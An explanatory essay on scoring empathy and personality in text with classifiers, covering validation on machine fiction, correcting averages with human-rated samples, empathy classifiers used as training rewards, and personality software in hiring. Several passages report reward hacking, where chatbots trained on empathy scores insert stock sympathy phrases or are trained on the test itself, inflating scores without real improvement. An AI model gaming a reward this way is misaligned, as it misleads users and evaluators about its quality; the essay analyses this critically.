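A classifier trained on human writing can do well on machine text when readers can see what it is supposed to detect. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) studied settings in stories, which are not a psychological construct. They used BERT-type classifiers that sort sentences by how they present space, for example as somewhere a character moves through or as a source of atmosphere. Because they had trained the classifiers on human fiction, they checked them on machine text by having two people label 600 sentences from English and German stories by four language models.

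The classifiers matched the final labels for 78.0 percent of the sentences, close to the 79.2 percent on which the two human labellers had initially agreed. Accuracy was between 77.3 and 85.3 percent in six of the eight combinations of model and language, but for Mistral it was 72.0 percent in English and 62.7 percent in German. Mistral sometimes wrote garbled sentences that the human labellers put in the "no space" category, while the classifiers, trained on well-formed prose, tended to label them as having a setting. Validating the classifiers on GPT-4.1's stories alone would not have revealed this problem.

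The classifiers also made a systematic error that overall accuracy doesn't show. The human raters put 191 of the 600 sentences, or 32 percent, in the "no space" category. The published precision and recall imply that the classifiers put 120 there, or 20 percent. A scorer can therefore label most texts correctly and still misstate how common a category is in the whole collection.

### Correcting an average with a rated sample

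A sample that people have rated can correct this kind of error. The method is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. The corrected average is

average score on all texts + average of (human rating − score) on the rated texts

Suppose a model scores 10,000 chatbot replies and marks 30 percent of them as empathic. People then rate a random sample of 400 and mark 45 percent as empathic. The model had marked 32 percent of the same 400, which is 13 percentage points lower. Adding 13 points to the model's 30 percent gives a corrected estimate of 43 percent for the full collection. This is lower than the sample's 45 percent because, by chance, the model marked a larger share of the sample as empathic than of the full collection.

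The uncertainty has two sources, the scores on all N texts and the differences on the n rated ones:

standard error = √( variance of scores / N + variance of differences / n )

The second part depends on how often the human and model labels differ. Suppose that in the sample, 80 replies are labelled empathic only by people and 28 only by the model. The difference is then +1 for the 80, −1 for the 28 and 0 for the rest, with an average of .13 and a variance of about .25. The standard error is .026, so the 95 percent interval extends about 5 points either side of the estimate.

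| Estimate | Share of empathic replies | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's scores on 10,000 replies | 30% | 29% to 31% |
| People's ratings of 400 replies | 45% | 40% to 50% |
| Corrected estimate | 43% | 38% to 48% |

The model's own estimate has by far the narrowest interval, but it is the only one that badly misestimates people's ratings. The correction fixes this error, but here it is no more precise than using the 400 human ratings without the model. The model disagrees with people on 108 of the 400 replies, which is too often for its other 9,600 scores to improve precision. If they disagreed on only 60, with people alone rating 56 of those replies empathic and the model alone rating 4 empathic, the corrected interval would narrow to about 39 to 47 percent.

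The calculation assumes that the rated replies are a random sample of the collection. If people rate only short replies, the correction may be wrong for long ones. Replies from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so 400 replies from 20 conversations contain less information than the formula assumes. Comparing two chatbots requires human ratings for both, because the model may score one too low and the other too high. Rohrbacher and colleagues' results for Mistral show how much the error can vary between systems.

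The corrected figure estimates the share of all 10,000 replies that these raters would call empathic under the same conditions. Raters who know that a machine wrote the text may give lower ratings, and outsiders may react differently from the users who received the replies. If raters mistake long replies for caring ones, the corrected figure will include that mistake, and rating more replies will make the figure more precise without removing the mistake.

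## What happens when the scores are used

Developers train chatbots to raise scores like these, and employers use personality predictions to screen job applicants. Scoring errors can therefore change what a chatbot writes or who gets an interview. Researchers have documented some of these effects, but others are still predictions.

### Empathy classifiers as training rewards

EmpRL, a method that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, describe, uses empathy scores to train a chatbot. The scores come from three classifiers that have no connection to personality questionnaires. Crowd workers had graded 3,084 replies on Reddit's mental health forums for emotional reaction (expressing feeling), interpretation (showing an understanding of the other person's situation) and exploration (asking about it). Each reply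 got a grade of no, weak or strong for each quality. Ma and colleagues trained one classifier per quality and used all three in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely:

1. The researchers fine-tune T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds.
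2. The classifiers grade the reply that the person in the conversation gave. These grades become the target.
3. T5 writes its own reply, and the same classifiers grade that too.
4. T5 gets a high reward if its grades match the target.
5. An algorithm adjusts T5, and the process repeats from step 2 with other conversations.

If each target is a single grade, the published reward formula simplifies to

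reward = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where each p is the probability that a classifier assigns to the target grade when it reads T5's reply. Three probabilities of .8 give a reward of .51, and three of .5 give only .125. The formula rewards matching a person's level of empathy, not showing as much empathy as possible. If the person asked no question, T5 loses reward for asking one, however kind the question is.

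Ma and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the reward when T5 drifts too far from its fine-tuned version, because a model trained only to maximize the reward can become incoherent. Without the penalty, T5's fluency got steadily worse during training.

The paper's automatic empathy measure, Emp-F1, compares the grades of T5's replies with those of human replies in new conversations. The same three classifiers grade both sets of replies, and their grades also provided the target and reward during training. Training raised Emp-F1 from 65.7 to 69.4 percent, which shows that T5 learned to match the classifiers' grades in conversations it hadn't seen. This doesn't establish that the replies became more empathetic, because any mistake the classifiers make during training recurs in the test.

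Optimising a score can also make it uninformative. Suppose 30 of a chatbot's 100 replies are attentive to the user, and 24 of those 30 contain "I'm sorry to hear that". Of the 70 inattentive replies, 14 contain the phrase. A classifier that marks replies with the phrase as empathetic is fairly useful, because 63 percent of them are attentive (24 of 38), compared with 10 percent of the others (6 of 62). If training rewards the phrase, the chatbot can learn to put it in all 100 replies. The classifier then marks every reply as empathetic, though still only 30 are attentive. Training could instead have made more replies attentive, but adding a phrase is easier to learn.

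EmpRL's target limits this risk, because adding sympathy to every reply would lower the match wherever the person had expressed none. Its human evaluation is also fairly encouraging. Three graduate students from the research team rated replies in 100 conversations from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Emp-F1 | Empathy as rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| MoEL | 59.3 | 2.11 |
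| CEM | 63.3 | 2.22 |
| CASE | 64.7 | 2.27 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.8 | 4.19 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 67.7 | 3.20 |
| EmpRL | 69.4 | 3.73 |

EmpRL's replies got higher empathy ratings than those of Llama 3, a much larger model, and far higher than those of three older systems built for empathetic conversation. Across the six systems, Emp-F1 and the ratings correlate at about .65. But ChatGPT has about the same Emp-F1 score as CASE, one of the older systems, even though raters scored ChatGPT well above every other system. When raters compared replies from ChatGPT and EmpRL directly, they preferred ChatGPT's in 44 percent of cases and EmpRL's in 10 percent, with the rest tied. So Emp-F1 can be a poor way to rank chatbots by empathy even if it accurately measures how similar their replies are to human ones.

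The raters didn't score the version of T5 from before reinforcement learning, so their ratings can't show how much the reward contributed. EmpRL's advantage over Llama 3 in overall preference is also weaker than the paper suggests. Ma and colleagues mark 42 wins against 35 losses as statistically significant, but a sign test on those numbers gives a p-value of about .5.

Majumder, Gelbukh and colleagues (2021) made the missing comparison for an earlier system. In *Exemplars-guided Empathetic Response Generation Controlled by the Elements of Human Communication*, they trained a chatbot with and without extra terms based on similar empathy classifiers and a sentiment score. The extra terms raised its empathy rating from 3.55 to 3.76, but fluency fell slightly. They also report that classifier-based scores agreed well with human ratings across the systems they tested. So training on such classifiers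 can improve the responses readers see, at least when the classifiers are used in small amounts.

Majumder and colleagues weighted each extra term at a tenth of the main training objective, because higher weights made the replies "vapid and repetitive". Even at this low weight, raters found slightly more emotional presence in the chatbot's replies than in people's (2.02 to 1.95 on a three-point scale), but found people's replies much more empathetic overall (4.48 to 3.76).

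The classifier that graded interpretation was also barely more accurate than a program that always answered "no" would be. It was correct 84.5 percent of the time, and 84.4 percent of the Reddit replies show no interpretation. Its F1 of .84 is better than the .77 such a program would get, so it had learned something, but not much for a classifier used as a training signal.

Newer rewards have similar problems. In *Echo-N1* (2025), an empathy reward model was 93 percent accurate on data like its training data and 69 percent accurate on other data. A chatbot trained only on the reward model's output soon reached the top of the reward scale and then got worse on held-out data. Adding a "process" term to the reward gave steady improvement. *RLVER* (2025) reports that models trained on emotion rewards without a thinking step before each reply tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here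 for you".

*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) reports that language models reuse the same empathic moves, such as validating a feeling, from one turn to the next at nearly twice the rate of human supporters. Standard similarity measures don't detect this repetition because the wording changes. Adding a reward for varied moves to a small model's empathy reward cut the repetition by 26 percent and raised the model's overall empathy score by 25 percent. Varying the moves within a single turn without regard to quality lowered empathy.

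These results come partly from automatic scores, so readers need to check them, as they did EmpRL's. Checking is harder when developers train chatbots on the tests. *MICA* (2026) bases its training reward on EMPA, a framework for evaluating empathetic dialogue. The chatbot receives a reward for each step that brings a simulated user's estimated needs closer to zero. A chatbot trained this way should do well on EMPA, so its EMPA score is no longer independent evidence of empathy.

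Training on empathy scores has produced repetitive replies and falling validation scores, but harm to users is so far mostly a prediction. Giorgi and colleagues warn that a chatbot built to be agreeable, or to match its user's style, could reinforce a toxic message by going along with it.

### Commercial personality scores in hiring

Employers can buy software that estimates applicants' personalities from their résumés or social media profiles. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested two such products, Humantic AI and Crystal, between November 2020 and September 2021. Both score applicants on DiSC, a commercial test of four traits, and Humantic AI also gives Big Five scores. The DiSC website advises against using the test for pre-employment screening. Humantic AI advertised 80 to 100 percent accuracy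 and Crystal advertised 80 percent, but neither company explained how it had calculated the figure.

The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects and submitted different versions of their résumés and profiles. They tested whether scores stayed the same when something irrelevant changed, not whether the scores matched anyone's true personality. A score that changes for irrelevant reasons can't be a valid basis for decisions about individuals. By a common standard in psychological testing, scores from two versions should correlate at .90 or higher. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations across traits.

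| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same résumé in two file formats | .82 to .92 | .98 to .998 |
| Résumé with and without a LinkedIn link | not tested | .08 to .69 |
| Résumé and LinkedIn profile | .23 to .53 | −.31 to .30 |
| Same résumé a month later | identical | .96 to .998 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | .53 to .87 | .23 to .77 |

The last row is the least damaging because the students may have edited their profiles in the meantime. Humantic AI's correlations between résumés and profiles come from only the 27 students whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn.

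Crystal's figures for résumés and LinkedIn profiles are harder to excuse, because the researchers submitted both on the same day. If both sources measured the same trait equally well, with unrelated errors, scores from either source could correlate with the least stable trait at no more than √.23, or .48. The two sources would rank a pair of applicants in the same order only about 57 to 68 percent of the time. Yet the products let employers rank an applicant scored from a résumé against one scored from LinkedIn.

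Crystal also shows that a repeatable score can be unreliable. It gave identical scores when the researchers resubmitted a file, but some students' "steadiness" scores doubled or halved between a plain-text résumé and a PDF.

Humantic AI's problem with links arose because it permanently connected an email address and a LinkedIn link that appeared in the same document. An otherwise blank résumé with that email address then received the LinkedIn profile's personality score. The researchers also changed a profile's score by submitting a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

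Rhea and colleagues found that the scores were unstable, but they had no hiring decisions to examine and so did not show that anyone was unfairly rejected. Both products may also have changed since 2021. Still, an employer who used the scores to decide whom to interview would have let file formats and links affect that decision.

Other automated assessments have better evidence. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s 2022 Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* reports some evidence of validity for models trained on observers' judgements of applicants. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (2025) studied a chatbot that infers personality from conversation. Applicants' wish to make a good impression distorted its scores less than it distorted questionnaire answers, but the scores also had lower predictive validity. The most relevant criterion for hiring is later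 performance at work, so *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, recommends testing scores against future job-related outcomes as well as recruiters' opinions.

The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition based on biometric data, such as faces and voices, at work and in education. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude systems that infer emotions from written text without biometric data from this ban, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. Freshfields points out that typing patterns count as biometric data, so a system that also analyses how someone types could fall under the ban.

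### When applicants write with AI

Rhea and colleagues finished their audit before ChatGPT existed. An application letter may now contain an applicant's ideas in a chatbot's wording, and a scorer trained on human authors can't separate the two.

In the rewriting experiments by Sourati and colleagues, a chatbot's polishing reduced classifiers' advantage over guessing by about 39 percent for personality, 47 percent for empathy and 85 percent for age.

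Chatbot rewriting weakened some links between personality and word use more than others. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was .19 before rewriting and .20 after. The link between openness and long words stopped being significant, which would happen if the chatbot added long words to everyone's text. Counting the links that lost significance exaggerates the effect of rewriting, though. The link between extraversion and pronouns also stopped being significant, but its correlation fell only from .064 to .055.

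How much a rewritten text still reveals about its author also depends on the tool. *Secret Keepers* (2024) found that Gemini removed more of this information than GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, and that asking for a rephrased text tended to remove more than asking for corrected grammar. Real applicants may edit only a few sentences. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which studied traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts, therefore treats the effect of rewriting every text in full as an upper limit.

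Mixed authorship is a bigger problem for comparisons between applicants than for averages. Suppose half of the applicants use a chatbot, which raises their predicted agreeableness by a quarter of a standard deviation, and an employer interviews the top-scoring tenth. If the two halves are otherwise alike and scores follow a bell curve, about 12 percent of those who used the chatbot get an interview, compared with 8 percent of those who didn't. Subtracting a quarter of a standard deviation from everyone's score wouldn't change the ranking, and the employer can't correct only the inflated scores without knowing who used the chatbot.

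Sourati and colleagues predict an effect of this kind in hiring, where polished applications could beat more distinctive ones, but they didn't test it. Evidence from real applicants is limited and points to small overall changes so far. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, compared applicants' average scores on common pre-employment tests before and after ChatGPT's release. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, the averages hardly changed. This is good evidence against widespread score inflation on those tests, but the tests didn't compute personality scores from free text. Some applicants could also have gained without changing the average much. If 5 percent of them gained half a standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations.

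Agreement between a score and human ratings doesn't show who wrote an answer, because human raters may also give a polished answer a high rating. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) argues more generally that such agreement doesn't establish that an applicant's answer contains enough evidence for a recommendation. An employer who wants to know how an applicant writes or reasons without help would have to observe that directly.

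### Ranking chatbots and judging fitness for therapy

Giorgi and colleagues report that ChatGPT lacks empathy and personality, and conclude from this that its role in therapy needs more careful evaluation. The recommendation is sensible, but ChatGPT would need the same evaluation even if it had scored highest. A high score could do more harm than a low one if a company presented it as proof that a chatbot was safe for people in distress.

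Therapy also has aims that an empathy or emotion score can miss. *Do You Understand How I Feel?* (2026) modelled therapeutic conversations and compared a strategy that maximises the patient's positive sentiment with one based on real sessions. The sentiment-maximising strategy met more of the researchers' requirements, but therapists in the real sessions didn't follow it, and the researchers concluded that therapists may have goals besides improving sentiment. A therapist might, for example, raise a painful subject that makes a patient feel worse for an hour. Judging whether a chatbot is fit for therapy requires measuring what happens to patients, including those in a crisis.

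Rankings of ordinary chatbots also inherit the population on which researchers built the scorer. Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their agreeableness and empathy models mostly on Americans who speak only English, and that the models may fail for other groups. For two chatbots A and B, the difference in predicted scores is

score of A − score of B = Σ w_f × (share of f in A's text − share of f in B's text)

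where w_f is again the weight of feature f. An error that raises all chatbots' scores equally cancels out, but errors in the weights don't if the chatbots use different words.

Suppose chatbot A says "great" where chatbot B, built for British users, says "lovely". If Americans who described themselves as agreeable often wrote "great", the word might get a weight of +5. If few Americans in the sample wrote "lovely", it may get no weight. When each word makes up 2 percent of its chatbot's text, A scores 0.10 higher on agreeableness because of dialect alone. British users might find B at least as warm, but when chatbots have similar scores, this difference could determine which ranks higher.

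Nobody has measured how much dialect affects published chatbot rankings. But models that predict depression from language have failed to generalize across racial groups in the United States, which shows that the relation between words and psychological measures can differ even within one country. If developers used a chatbot ranking as a target, they might also teach chatbots everywhere to sound like agreeable American Facebook users from around 2010.

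A single empathy score can hide problems that users notice. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) found that language models predicted average empathy ratings better than they predicted ratings of separate aspects of empathy. Users complained that chatbots offered solutions before acknowledging their feelings, or became less empathetic as the conversation went on. A chatbot that acknowledges feelings too late and one that becomes less empathetic after ten turns could have the same average score.

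### Using a score to decide what to read

Giorgi and colleagues make a reasonable case for using their scores alongside human judgement. Human ratings are expensive and hard to standardise, while a program can score a million replies by the same rule. The scores are also easier to interpret than many standard measures of dialogue quality, which may show that two chatbots differ but not how.

A developer could use these strengths when updating a customer-support chatbot. Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 2,000 messages, and the predicted empathy score drops. Because the score is a weighted sum, the developer can use the formula above to calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to the drop. The new version may apologise less, or write more about refunds. The developer then has people read pairs of old and new replies, starting with those where the score changed most,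 to find out whether the service got worse.

A weak proxy is good enough for this purpose because a false alarm wastes only some reading time. Missed problems are more serious. A new version could apologise as often as the old one while ignoring more of what users ask, and its score might not change. The developer therefore also needs people to rate a random sample of replies, including ones the score didn't flag, and can use their ratings to correct the average score.

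Comparing two versions of one chatbot on the same messages also avoids some of the problems with rankings, since the topics are identical and the dialect probably is too. The comparison is less informative if the developer trained the new version to raise the score, because the score should then rise whether or not the new version treats users better.
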